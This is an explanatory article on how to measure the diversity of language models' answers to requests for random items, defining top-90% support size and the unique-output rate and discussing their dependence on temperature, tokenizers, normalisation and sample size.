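# Support size and unique-output rate as measures of diversity in language-model random generation

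## What does it mean to ask a language model for a random answer?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are language models further trained to follow instructions. People often ask them for something random, such as a city, a first name or a number between 1 and 10. A single reply shows very little about the model's behaviour, because any city is a correct reply to "Name a random city. Output ONLY the answer." Sending the same request a hundred times shows how much the replies vary. They may include only four or five different cities, or dozens.

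Two simple measures describe that spread. Top-90% support size is the smallest number of first tokens (roughly, opening pieces of text) that together account for at least 90% of the model's probability. The unique-output rate is the number of different answers divided by the number of samples. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, used both in tests on 102 requests for random names, cities, animals, foods and similar things.

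### From logits to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is often one token, while a rarer name such as Valparaíso usually takes several. At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. With z(v) for the logit of token v and τ for the temperature, the probability of v is

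p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Suppose there were only three tokens, "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Lima", with logits 5, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At temperature 2 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, but "Paris" stays first and "Lima" last at any setting. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token takes everything.

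Ordinary software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. Many services first trim the list by top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. At temperature 1, setting p = 0.9 removes "Lima" from the example, while p = 1 removes nothing. The draw itself is properly random, so if the answers cluster, the cause is the uneven probabilities that the model produces.

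After each draw, the software appends the token to the text and the model computes a new distribution for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If "San" is the first token 10% of the time, "Francisco" follows it 60% of the time, and the answer almost always ends there, then "San Francisco" comes up in about 6% of replies. The first-token distribution, which gives the probability of every possible first token, provides only the first factor in that product.

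Repeated samples are independent when every request opens a new conversation with the same prompt. The model has no record of its earlier replies, so it cannot avoid cities it has already named, as a person listing ten random cities would. All the variety has to come from the model's probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues drew 100 such samples per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. Outside the laboratory, it is less certain which settings apply. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, tested 105 models through a commercial gateway and found that 47 of the routes gave answers just as varied at a requested temperature of 0 as at 1.

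### Stated, implicit and open requests

A request for the roll of a fair die specifies a distribution, with six outcomes of probability one sixth each, but a request for a random city leaves the distribution implicit. The user presumably does not want the same capital every time, but has not said whether all cities should be equally likely or whether more populous cities should come up more often. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) faced the same ambiguity when they asked for random baby names, because a model could draw evenly from all names or follow their frequencies among actual babies. They used United States births in 2022 for comparison, describing them only as a reasonable baseline.

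An open request, such as "Name a tree" or "Suggest a title for my story", does not mention chance. A model that returns the same tree every time is still following the instruction, although a user who asks again would probably welcome a different one.

For a die roll, an external random number generator is the better tool. Baldelli and colleagues agree that it is exact and takes less compute than a trained model. A language model can then turn the generator's number into a choice by itself. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the random number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal intervals and correctly returned the fifth colour. But when Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run sampling code, the results hardly varied from run to run, probably because the execution environment restarted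 from the same internal state each time. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock fixed this in Gemini 3.0 Pro, but worked less reliably in the older Gemini 2.5.

The recipe with the colours needs a list to choose from, and implicit and open requests don't supply one. A user who wants a random city could take a gazetteer, choose weights for its entries and draw from it, but would then have done most of the work that the request was meant to hand over. Cities are also an easy case, because lists of them exist. When Zhang and colleagues wanted occupations that begin with the letter A, they could think of only 17 themselves, and nobody has a list of all plausible character names or all decent premises for a short story. In such cases the model's own distribution is the only generator available, so its quality matters more.

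### How strongly current models bunch their answers

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world", with the default temperature and reasoning level. The vast majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile", whether or not the account had a chat history. A single answer of Valparaíso looks random, much more so than Paris would, so the lack of randomness shows only when the prompt is repeated.

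That demonstration used one prompt. Parikh's census is much wider and, with data up to early October 2026, covers recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Parikh sent each model 96 requests for a one-word answer, nearly always eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. These are open requests, such as "Name a tree", so they test what models do when nobody asks for randomness. Across all 105 models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. "Pick a word", which allows any English word, produced "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses.

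Most of the models also vary little from run to run, which pooled figures like these might not reveal. Parikh also reports the number of different answers per model as a share of its runs, which with eight runs cannot fall below 12.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21%, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%, Claude Fable 5.1 18% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, or roughly one and a half different answers in eight runs. Microsoft's more lightly tuned Phi-4 reached 62%, so not all language models are this repetitive. The instruction to give a single word does not explain the repetition either, since "oak" led just as strongly when Parikh dropped it. The favourite answer depends on the language of the request. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) compared 44 languages and found "serendipity" on top only in English, with "sun" in Russian and Spanish and "cat"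 in Japanese and Polish.

People also favour certain answers, but less strongly than models do. For 20 of the categories, published norms record what human participants named first, and the top answer took 36% of human responses, compared with 69% of model responses. For 14 of these categories, Parikh computed the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same entropy as the observed distribution. Counting one vote per model, it was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is rough because the human participants were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A more varied population would probably widen the gap.

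Explicitly asking for randomness does not remove the problem. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100 and received 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they forbade 42, the answer was 37 in 52% of calls. When they asked it to choose option A with 70% probability and option B with 30%, it returned A every time. The same model gave the correct 70% and 30% when asked in a single call to write down the probabilities, so a misreading of the instruction cannot be the cause.

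*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) is the broadest test of whether models can sample from a stated distribution. It covers 11 models and 15 distributions, from a weighted coin to the heavy-tailed Cauchy, and applies a standard statistical test to each set of 1,000 numbers. When a single response had to contain all 1,000 numbers, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models passed on none. A model writing one long response can condition on the numbers it has already written and compensate for them, which probably explains the difference. With 1,000 samples, the test also detects fairly modest deviations, so a model can fail without collapsing onto one value.

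Gu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Gemini and Qwen3 models, using 1,024 independent samples per distribution, and no temperature or top-p setting in the range they tested fixed the problem. They also measured the probabilities directly, asking the instruction-following model OLMo3-7B-Think for a uniform digit from 0 to 9 with reasoning switched off. Of the first-token probability it assigned to the ten digits, 69% went to the digit 3. Its pretrained predecessor, which had learned only to continue text, put no more than 14% on any digit. Much of the concentration therefore seems to appear during the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, although the pretrained models were not reliable samplers either. Baldelli and colleagues point out that neither stage of training encourages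 a model to spread its probability, because the first optimises the prediction of existing text and the second rewards successful, compliant or preferred responses.

This affects anyone who uses models in bulk. Writers of multiple-choice tests need the position of the correct answer to vary. Zhao and colleagues explicitly asked for uniform positions, but GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of its correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, a pattern that a student could exploit without reading the questions. Synthetic data, meaning artificial examples for training or testing other systems, has a similar problem. In the same study, they asked Llama 3.3 to describe people wearing coats in seven colours, with each colour equally frequent, and 96% of the coats were green. The problem is even plainer in brainstorming, where repeated suggestions add no new ideas.

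Gu and colleagues use a security example to show the harm that non-uniform choices can cause. Their prompt told a model to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not predict the choice. An attacker who always strikes the least-inspected server succeeds 75% of the time against a uniform inspector, but succeeded 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

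### Four meanings of diversity

"Diverse" can mean at least four things in these studies, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

Breadth is the number of different answers that a model gives or could give. Top-90% support size mainly measures breadth at the first token, and the unique-output rate mainly measures it over finished answers. Evenness is how equally the probability is spread over those answers. Zhang and colleagues asked Google's Gemma-7B-instruct for a random number from 1 to 10 a thousand times. Eight of the ten numbers appeared at least once, a breadth of eight, but over 60% of the answers were five. The entropy of the answers, H = −Σ p ln p, was 1.16, so the effective number of answers, exp(H), was about 3.2. A uniform choice among three answers would have about the same entropy.

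How well a model's answers match a target distribution is separate from how evenly they are spread, and a more even spread can make the match worse. One of the target distributions in Jang and colleagues' tests puts 50% on option 1, 50% on option 5 and nothing on the three between. GPT-4o always returned option 1. Total variation distance, a common measure of mismatch, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. GPT-4o's answers are 0.5 from the target by this measure. A model that spread its answers equally over all five options would have a broader and more even output, but would be 0.6 from the target.

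When a request leaves the target distribution implicit, somebody has to choose one before the answers can be compared with it. In the "country" category of Parikh's census, 66% of the American participants named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. The models' answers were more evenly spread but less like people's answers, and whether that counts for or against the models depends on what the user wanted.

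Usefulness is the hardest of the four to measure. A useful answer must at least be valid, meaning that it belongs to the requested category and follows the requested format. In the census, Phi-4 gave the most answers that no other model gave. When Parikh checked 22 of them by hand, 15 were good examples of their category, such as "pectolite" and "chrysanthemum". Most of the others were words like "barometer" for a type of weather, which increase breadth without being useful. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore measure validity and diversity separately. They define validity as the total probability that a model assigns to valid answers, and diversity as the effective number of answers among the valid ones, divided by how many valid answers exist. This definition of diversity works well for dice and number ranges, where the valid answers can be counted, but nobody knows how many valid story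 ideas exist. It also treats all valid answers as equally good, though a user who asks for ten story ideas would have little use for the same plot with ten different heroes.

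## How is top-90% support size computed, and what does it measure?

Top-90% support size uses only the probability distribution over the answer's first token, so it needs no list of valid answers. The software runs the model once on the prompt, takes the logits for that token and converts them to probabilities with softmax. It then adds the probabilities from largest to smallest until the total reaches 90%. The top-90% support size is the number of tokens added.

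Let p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_V be the sorted probabilities of all V tokens in the vocabulary. For any threshold q between 0 and 1, the support size is

S(q) = min { k : p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k ≥ q },

and Baldelli and colleagues report S(0.9) at temperature 1.

The count describes answers only if the first token is part of the answer. The instruction "Output ONLY the answer" discourages openings such as "Sure" or "A random city is". Baldelli and colleagues also turn off reasoning in the models that would otherwise write it before replying. With reasoning on, the first token would be the start of the reasoning, and its distribution would have little to do with the choice of city.

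### A worked example

Suppose a model asked for a random city has only seven possible first tokens, with probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Adding these in order gives running totals of 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93 for the first five tokens. The total first passes 90% at the fifth token, so the top-90% support size is 5. At a threshold of 50%, the size is 2.

Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would keep the same five tokens, since it builds its candidate set by the same rule. Support size is the number of tokens in that set. Baldelli and colleagues count these tokens but do not restrict sampling to them, so in the example 7% of the answers would still begin with one of the two remaining tokens.

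The support of a discrete distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. Softmax computes each probability from an exponential, which is always positive, so a language model's literal support is its whole vocabulary, whether the prompt asks for a weekday or for any English word. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that temperature changes the probabilities but not the support. A useful count therefore has to leave out very improbable tokens, and researchers have set the threshold in different places.

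### What the count leaves out

Two other summaries of the same distribution help show what support size leaves out. One is the entropy-based effective number, exp(H), applied here to first tokens instead of whole answers. The entropy of the worked example is 1.58, so its effective number is about 4.9. The other is 1/Σp², the inverse of the probability that two independent draws give the same token. In the example that probability is 0.256, so the inverse is about 3.9.

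Both numbers equal m when m tokens are equally likely and fall below m when the probabilities are uneven. Support size, by contrast, is 0.9m rounded up when m tokens are equally likely (90 for a hundred tokens), and it can stay the same while the distribution becomes much more lopsided. The three distributions below all have a top-90% support size of 5.

| First-token probabilities | Top-90% support size | Top-50% support size | Entropy-based effective number | Inverse sum of squares |
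|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.76, six of 0.04 | 5 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Worked example | 5 | 2 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Five of 0.20 | 5 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A user would easily notice the difference between the first and last distributions. Two requests to the first model would open with the same token 59% of the time, compared with 20% for the last. Top-90% support size does not reflect this difference because it only counts the tokens needed for the running total to pass 90%. The first model's top token has 76% of the probability, and it takes four minor tokens to bring the total past 90%. The count therefore measures breadth and gives very little information about evenness.

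Top-90% support size also doesn't depend on how probability is distributed beyond the threshold. If we replace the last two tokens in the worked example, which together hold 7%, with 700 tokens of 0.01% each, the top-90% support size is still 5. The inverse sum of squares rises only from 3.90 to 3.94, because squaring makes small probabilities negligible. The entropy-based number rises from 4.9 to 7.3, because rare tokens add to entropy out of proportion to their probability. If the 700 tokens are unusual but real cities, the entropy-based number captures diversity that is barely reflected in the other two. It would rise just as much if they were junk, because all three numbers depend only on the tokens' probabilities.

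### An exact number for one prompt

Support size can be calculated exactly from the logits, without sampling, because one pass through the model gives the whole first-token distribution. Sampling could not replace this calculation when the distribution is broad. A hundred answers can reveal at most a hundred different first tokens, and a token with a probability of 0.1% would appear in only about one in ten sets of a hundred answers. Baldelli and colleagues report average support sizes in the hundreds for several models after one kind of fine-tuning. They could not have found sizes that large from their 100 samples per prompt.

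The drawback is that computing support size generally requires the model's logits. Anyone can read them from a model whose weights are public, as all 12 models in that study are, but commercial services usually return the probabilities of a few top tokens at most. Those probabilities are enough if they total at least 90%. For example, if the five most probable tokens total 93%, the support size can be computed from those five alone. If the top twenty total only 60%, we know only that the support size is more than twenty.

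The support size is also exact only for the particular prompt. "Name a random city" and "Pick a random city" produce different distributions, so a study's average depends on which requests it includes. Baldelli and colleagues resample their 102 prompts to compute intervals that estimate how much the average would vary with another selection of similar requests.

### Threshold and temperature

The 90% threshold is a convention, and other thresholds can give very different support sizes. In the example with 700 rare tokens, the size is 5 at 90% but 605 at 99%.

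Real models behave in a similar way. Verine and colleagues estimated how many tokens can sensibly come next at a given point in a text. They used a strong model from the Llama 3.1 family as a proxy for human language and counted the tokens that make up its top-p probability mass, measuring along whole texts instead of only at the start of an answer. They report the results as shares of the vocabulary and call them approximate upper bounds. For CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the share was 0.03% at a threshold of 0.9, 0.08% at 0.95 and 8.08% at 0.99. For WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts, it was 3.86%, 7.80% and 24.9%. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the programming figure rises from roughly 40 tokens at 0.9 to roughly 10,000 at 0.99.

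The threshold affects comparisons as well as absolute numbers. At 0.9, stories have more than a hundred times the support of programs, but at 0.99 they have only three times as much. The lower threshold mostly captures choices the model makes often, while the higher one also includes a long tail of tokens it almost never picks, many of which may be errors. Reporting the count at two or three thresholds would show whether a result depends on the tail, and if the logits are available, this can be done without running the model again.

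Temperature changes the count even though it cannot change the literal support. If the seven tokens of the worked example are the entire vocabulary, the top-90% support size is 3 at temperature 0.5, 5 at temperature 1 and 6 at temperature 2. The effect can be far larger with a realistic vocabulary. If the seven tokens share 99% of the probability in the same proportions and 100,000 others split the remaining 1% equally, the size is still 5 at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the 100,000 tokens together hold 93% of the probability, and the size rises to about 89,000. Real tails are less even than this, but Verine and colleagues make the more general point that only a tiny share of the vocabulary is acceptable at most positions, and softmax gives the unacceptable tokens some probability too, so a high temperature moves a great deal of probability onto them.

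Support size is hard to interpret without the temperature, because raising the temperature inflates it. Baldelli and colleagues use the same temperature before and after fine-tuning, so the increases they report come from changes in the models' own probabilities.

### Tokenizers

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is harder to hold constant because each model family has its own. Suppose the second and third tokens in the worked example, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.15, begin the names of two different cities. Another tokenizer might start both names with the same token, such as "San". That token would have a probability of 0.40, and the top-90% support size would fall from 5 to 4, even though every city is as likely as before.

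The size can also rise without any change in the cities, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for the same word with and without a leading space, or with a lowercase and a capital first letter. If the most probable token in the example were split into two such variants with a probability of 0.20 each, the size would rise to 6.

Baldelli and colleagues correct for tokenizer differences in a different measure, perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Perplexity depends on how many tokens the text contains, so they also report bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the text's length in bytes. Together, the two figures give an average token length in their test texts of about 4.3 bytes for Gemma 3 and 4.5 for GPT-OSS, so the tokenizers split ordinary prose into pieces of similar length. This is only weak evidence that support sizes are comparable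 across the two models, because prose consists mostly of common words, while top-90% support size depends on how a tokenizer splits the beginnings of names such as Valparaíso or Ouagadougou.

No similar correction exists for support size. Verine and colleagues divide their counts by vocabulary size, which suits their question about how small the set of acceptable tokens is. Dividing by vocabulary size would not solve this problem, because one vocabulary can be twice as large as another just by covering more languages or programming terms, while the number of ways to begin an English city name may be almost the same.

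The measure is therefore safest for comparing a model with a modified version of itself, because both share a tokenizer. Between model families, a gap of 20% or 30% could easily come from the tokenizers alone, but a large gap is still informative. The original Llama-3.2-3B averages 28.9 first tokens and the original Gemma-3-4B averages 2.6, an elevenfold difference that is unlikely to come from how their tokenizers split names.

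### Averaging over prompts

Summarizing a model with a single figure also requires averaging over prompts, and the mean and median can differ widely. Baldelli and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with soft-target fine-tuning, which uses the exact next-token probabilities of known distributions. Across 102 prompts, its mean top-90% support size rose from 3.5 to 536, and its median rose from 2 to 211. Both increased more than a hundredfold, but on half of the prompts the fine-tuned model's support size was about 211 tokens or fewer, well under half the mean.

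The mean is so much higher than the median because the counts have no effective upper limit. A mean of 536 over 102 prompts means a total of about 54,700 tokens. If the model needed 20,000 tokens to reach 90% on one prompt, that prompt alone would supply more than a third of the total. The published 95% interval is 238 to about 1,000 for the mean but only 181 to 271 for the median, so a few prompts probably have a strong influence on the mean.

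Comparisons between models also depend on whether the mean or the median is used. After the same fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B has a mean support size of 289 and a median of 166. Qwen3-14B's support is 1.9 times as large by the mean and 1.3 times as large by the median. Differences between the models' tokenizers could explain the gap in medians.

The larger counts also appear to be rounded, probably in steps of 30 tokens. Every published median above 60 is either one more than a multiple of 30, such as 91, 151 and 211, or midway between two such numbers, which can happen when the number of prompts is even. The rounding hardly matters for a rise from 2 to 211, but it means that a difference of 20 or 30 tokens between two fine-tuned models may not be meaningful.

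Support sizes vary partly because prompts allow different numbers of answers. A request for a random day of the week has seven valid answers, so if each day begins with a different token, an even choice among them gives a support size of 7. A much larger support size has to include spelling variants or invalid openings. A request for a random word could reasonably give a support size in the thousands. The mean weights every extra token equally, so the word prompts affect it far more than the day prompts. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the counts, reduces this imbalance. For three prompts with support sizes of 2, 20 and 2,000, the ordinary mean is 674, the geometric mean 43 and the median 20.

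### Other definitions of support

Some researchers use a fixed cutoff on individual probabilities instead of a running total. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a traveller and a list of 300 American airports, and asked for the probability of each destination. The models wrote the probabilities as text, because reading them from logits was not feasible at the scale of the study. The literal support is informative here because a model can leave out an airport, but it grows with every repetition. For departures from Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B gave 19 airports a non-zero probability in one run and 32 in at least one of 20 runs. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the corresponding counts were 29 and 100.

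Huang and colleagues measure the breadth of the pooled distribution by counting only outcomes with a probability above 0.001. An airport that received 1% in one run and nothing in the other 19 has a pooled probability of 0.0005, so it is not counted.

This definition gives 7 on the worked example, because even the least likely token, at 0.03, is far above the 0.001 cutoff. It suits a list of 300 airports but would work badly for first tokens. The count is always below 1,000, since no more outcomes than that can each have a probability above 0.001. An even choice among 2,000 words would score zero, because each word would have a probability of 0.0005. The count can also fall as a distribution becomes broader. It drops from 7 to 5 when 700 tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each replace the last two tokens of the worked example.

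Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use a definition based on evenness in *LP-SFT*, a study of how to fine-tune models without destroying the plausible alternatives they had learned. At each position in a text, they keep the 30 most probable tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. Their effective support ratio is R = N₂/N₁, where N₁ is the entropy-based effective number of tokens and N₂ is the inverse of the sum of squared probabilities. R equals 1 when all tokens with nonzero probability are equally likely, and falls as a few of them dominate.

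The worked example has fewer than 30 tokens, so the trimming changes nothing, and R is 3.9/4.9, or about 0.80. R is 1 for both one certain token and ten equally likely ones, so Wang and colleagues read it together with N₁. When N₁ is within 0.3 of a whole number k and R is above 0.95, they call the distribution a plateau of k roughly equal alternatives. The worked example's N₁ of 4.9 is close enough to 5, but its R is too low. Its entropy matches that of an even choice among about five tokens, but its tokens are not equally likely. The top-90% support size doesn't show this difference, because it is 5 for both the worked example and five equally likely tokens.

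Wang and colleagues found that near-even distributions cluster at whole numbers of alternatives, including one to five and ten, in texts about general topics, code and mathematics. The cluster at ten comes largely from digits in places such as dates, web addresses and random identifiers, where the context leaves all ten digits about equally plausible. Instruction-tuned models generally had more near-even distributions over one to five tokens than their pretrained predecessors, but the difference weakened or reversed for larger sets.

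The limit of 30 tokens matters little when there are few alternatives, but it would hide most of the change that Baldelli and colleagues measured. After trimming, neither N₁ nor N₂ can exceed 30, while the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B has a median top-90% support size of about 211 first tokens across prompts.

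## How is the unique-output rate computed, and what does it depend on?

The unique-output rate counts different finished answers rather than first tokens, and it is computed from samples rather than logits. Baldelli and colleagues normalise the text of the 100 replies to each prompt, count the different strings, divide by 100 and average over prompts. A model that names 23 different cities in 100 replies to a prompt has a rate of 23% on that prompt. Averaged over prompts, the original Gemma-3-27B scores 5.8% and the original GPT-OSS-20B scores 36.2%.

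This procedure works with any model that accepts requests, including commercial ones that provide no probabilities, and the result does not depend on how a tokenizer splits names. It takes more computation than support size, because the 102 prompts require 10,200 generated answers per model instead of 102 passes. The researcher must also decide which answers count as the same and how many samples to draw.

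### Which answers count as the same

Normalising the text removes differences that do not matter, so that "Paris" and "paris." count once. Baldelli and colleagues do not state their rule in the paper, so anyone repeating the measurement would have to take it from their released code. The rule can change the rate substantially. Suppose ten requests for a random city return "Paris", "paris", "Paris.", "The Hague", "Hague", "Lima", "Lima", "São Paulo", "Sao Paulo" and "Tokyo". The model has named five cities, but the rate falls to 50% only after four clean-up steps.

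| Normalisation (each row adds a step) | Different strings | Unique-output rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90% |
| Ignore upper and lower case | 8 | 80% |
| Remove punctuation | 7 | 70% |
| Remove a leading "The" | 6 | 60% |
| Remove accents | 5 | 50% |

Real replies also vary in capitalization and punctuation. In another test, Baldelli and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B which online shop to try first for a leather wallet. The five replies they print from the original model are "Leatherman.com", "Levi's", "Levi's." and, twice, "LeatherMan.com". A raw count gives four different strings, but ignoring case and final full stops leaves two shops.

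Too much normalisation counts different answers as the same. One of the 102 prompts asks for a random programming language, and removing punctuation would turn "C", "C++" and "C#" into the same answer. Ignoring case would merge "Polish" and "polish" in reply to a request for a random word. Matching "NYC" with "New York City" requires grouping answers by meaning, which no rule about case or punctuation can do.

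The count also relies on short answers. When Baldelli and colleagues asked the original Gemma-3-27B for the coolest second-generation Pokémon, all five replies they print named Typhlosion, but each gave a differently worded reason, so counting unique strings would give five different answers. The instruction "Output ONLY the answer" is meant to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues told models to put the answer between curly braces, which let their software discard everything else.

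Using one rule for every model does not fully solve the problem, because formatting can change too. If extra training makes a model less consistent about ending its answers with a full stop, measured variety will rise under a rule that keeps punctuation, even though the model names no new cities.

### How the number of samples changes the rate

Let p(a) be the probability that a single reply, after normalisation, is the answer a. One reply misses a with probability 1 − p(a), and N independent replies all miss it with probability (1 − p(a))^N. So a appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p(a))^N. Adding these probabilities over all possible answers gives the expected number of different answers, and dividing by N gives the expected unique-output rate:

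E[rate] = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p(a))^N].

The addition is valid even though the answers compete for the same N samples, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the same sum for the expected number of different next tokens in repeated draws. They study training that rewards a model for correct solutions, and use the sum to show that as one token's probability approaches 1, the expected number of different tokens also approaches 1, however many draws there are. For whole answers, the lowest possible rate is therefore 1/N, or 1% for 100 samples.

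The table below applies the formula to two imaginary models. Model A gives each of 50 answers 2% of the time. Model B gives one answer 60% of the time and each of 400 others 0.1% of the time.

| Samples (N) | Different answers, model A | Rate, model A | Different answers, model B | Rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 91% | 5.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 43.4 | 43% | 39.1 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 5% | 253.9 | 25% |

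Model A's rate falls from 91% at 10 samples to 5% at 1,000, although the model has not changed. The first ten samples rarely repeat an answer, but once the model has produced all 50 of its answers, every further sample is a repeat. The ranking of the two models also reverses. Model A has the higher rate at 10 and 100 samples, but at 1,000 model B's rate is five times as high because more of model B's rare answers have appeared.

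Rates measured with different numbers of samples therefore cannot be compared. GPT-6.1 Sol's 21% in Parikh's eight-run census means fewer than two different answers in eight runs, while the original Qwen3-1.7B's similar 22.5% in Baldelli and colleagues' test means more than 22 in a hundred. The two tests also used different prompts, so the rates would not be comparable even with equal sample sizes.

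In a set of 100 samples, an answer with a probability of 5% is almost certain to appear, while one with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing. The rate therefore counts nearly all of a model's common answers but only some of its rare ones, and which rare ones it counts varies from set to set.

Because this selection changes between runs, the rate is somewhat noisy. For model A at N = 100, the number of different answers has a standard deviation of about 2, so two runs of the same test would typically differ by two or three percentage points. Averaging over 102 prompts removes most of this noise. The choice of prompts matters more. When Baldelli and colleagues resample their prompts, the 95% interval around the original Qwen3-14B's average of 10.9% runs from 9.2% to 12.6%.

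### Corrections from ecology

Species counts in ecology also depend on sample size. Someone who catches 1,000 insects in a wood will usually find more species than someone who catches 100 there, but fewer species per insect. Ecologists have two kinds of correction for this, and both use the number of times each species was caught. The unique-output rate discards the equivalent counts for outputs.

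Rarefaction reduces the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. Suppose 100 replies contain one answer 50 times, ten answers twice each and 30 answers once each. That makes 41 different answers, a rate of 41%. To compare this with an eight-run test, we could draw eight of the 100 replies at random, count the different answers and repeat the exercise many times. A formula gives the average directly. If answer a occurred n(a) times among N replies, the expected number of different answers in a random subset of m replies is

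Σ [1 − C(N − n(a), m) / C(N, m)],

where C(x, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from x. With m = 8 the result is 4.9 different answers, or a rate of 62%. This is the figure to set beside the eight-run test. Using 41% would make the model look much less varied than it is.

Rarefaction assumes that the replies are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Separate conversations with an unchanging model satisfy this assumption better than insect samples do, because insects of one species often gather in the same place. The assumption fails if the provider updates the model during sampling or if the researcher varies the prompt. Rarefaction can estimate how many distinct outputs a smaller sample would have contained, such as one of eight replies, but it can't extrapolate to a larger sample, such as one of 1,000.

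Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the probability that the next reply will be new. The estimate is the number of answers that occurred exactly once, divided by N. In the example it is 30/100, or 30%, so a larger sample should contain many new answers. If the prompt asks for a weekday and every day has come up several times, the estimate is zero.

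The Chao1 estimator, after the statistician Anne Chao, goes further and estimates the total number of answers. With D different answers, f₁ of them seen once and f₂ seen twice, it is

D + f₁² / (2f₂).

In the example, the estimate is 41 + 900/20 = 86. If many answers have occurred once and few have occurred twice, the model can probably produce many more that have not occurred yet. Chao1 estimates a lower bound because, even if the model can produce many very rare answers, few of them will appear in a small sample.

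Inconsistent formatting in language-model outputs can easily distort Chao1. Suppose ten of the 30 answers seen once were only variants of the most common answer, such as "Paris." for "Paris". Merging them leaves 31 different answers, 20 of them seen once, and lowers the estimate from 86 to 51. Ten inconsistently formatted replies in a hundred would have inflated the estimate by more than two thirds. Misspellings and invalid answers have a similar effect because they also tend to occur only once.

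Another, more basic difference from ecology is that a wood contains a finite number of insect species, while a language model gives every possible string some probability, so its total number of answers is not a meaningful quantity. Good–Turing avoids this problem because it estimates a probability instead of a total. For a model with public weights, even that estimate is largely unnecessary. One can add up the model's probabilities for the 41 answers and subtract the sum from 1, which gives the probability of a new answer almost exactly, apart from variants that normalisation would merge. Baldelli and colleagues' comparisons need no correction, because the sample size is the same for every model.

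### Ceilings set by the category

Even after correcting for sample size, the unique-output rate depends on how many valid answers a category has. For example, valid answers to "a random weekday" can produce a rate of at most 7% with 100 samples, because there are only seven weekdays.

Larger categories also limit the rate, though less obviously. If a model chose evenly among 195 countries, 100 samples would contain about 78 different ones on average, because some would repeat by chance. For the 118 chemical elements, the figure is about 68. An even choice would come close to 100% only for something like a random English word, which has tens of thousands of possible answers. Over these four prompts, an even sampler would average about 63%.

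An average over prompts therefore combines rates that have different maximums. A rate of 7% is the highest possible for weekdays but would be very low for cities. A model that went from always answering "Wednesday" to using all seven days would raise its rate on that prompt by only six points, while a modest improvement on cities could add 20 or 30 points. As with support size, the average mainly reflects the open categories.

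Zhang and colleagues' earlier version of the measure illustrates these ceilings. Their coverage-N is the number of different outputs in N samples, so the unique-output rate is coverage-N divided by N. They used N = 1,000 and tested three models before and after training them to spread their answers. For a random number from 1 to 10, coverage-1000 was 7–9 before training and 10, the maximum, in all three models afterwards. For baby names, it rose from 129–225 to 442–490. The unique-output rate after training would be only 1% for numbers, even though coverage was at its maximum, and 44% to 49% for names, where it was not.

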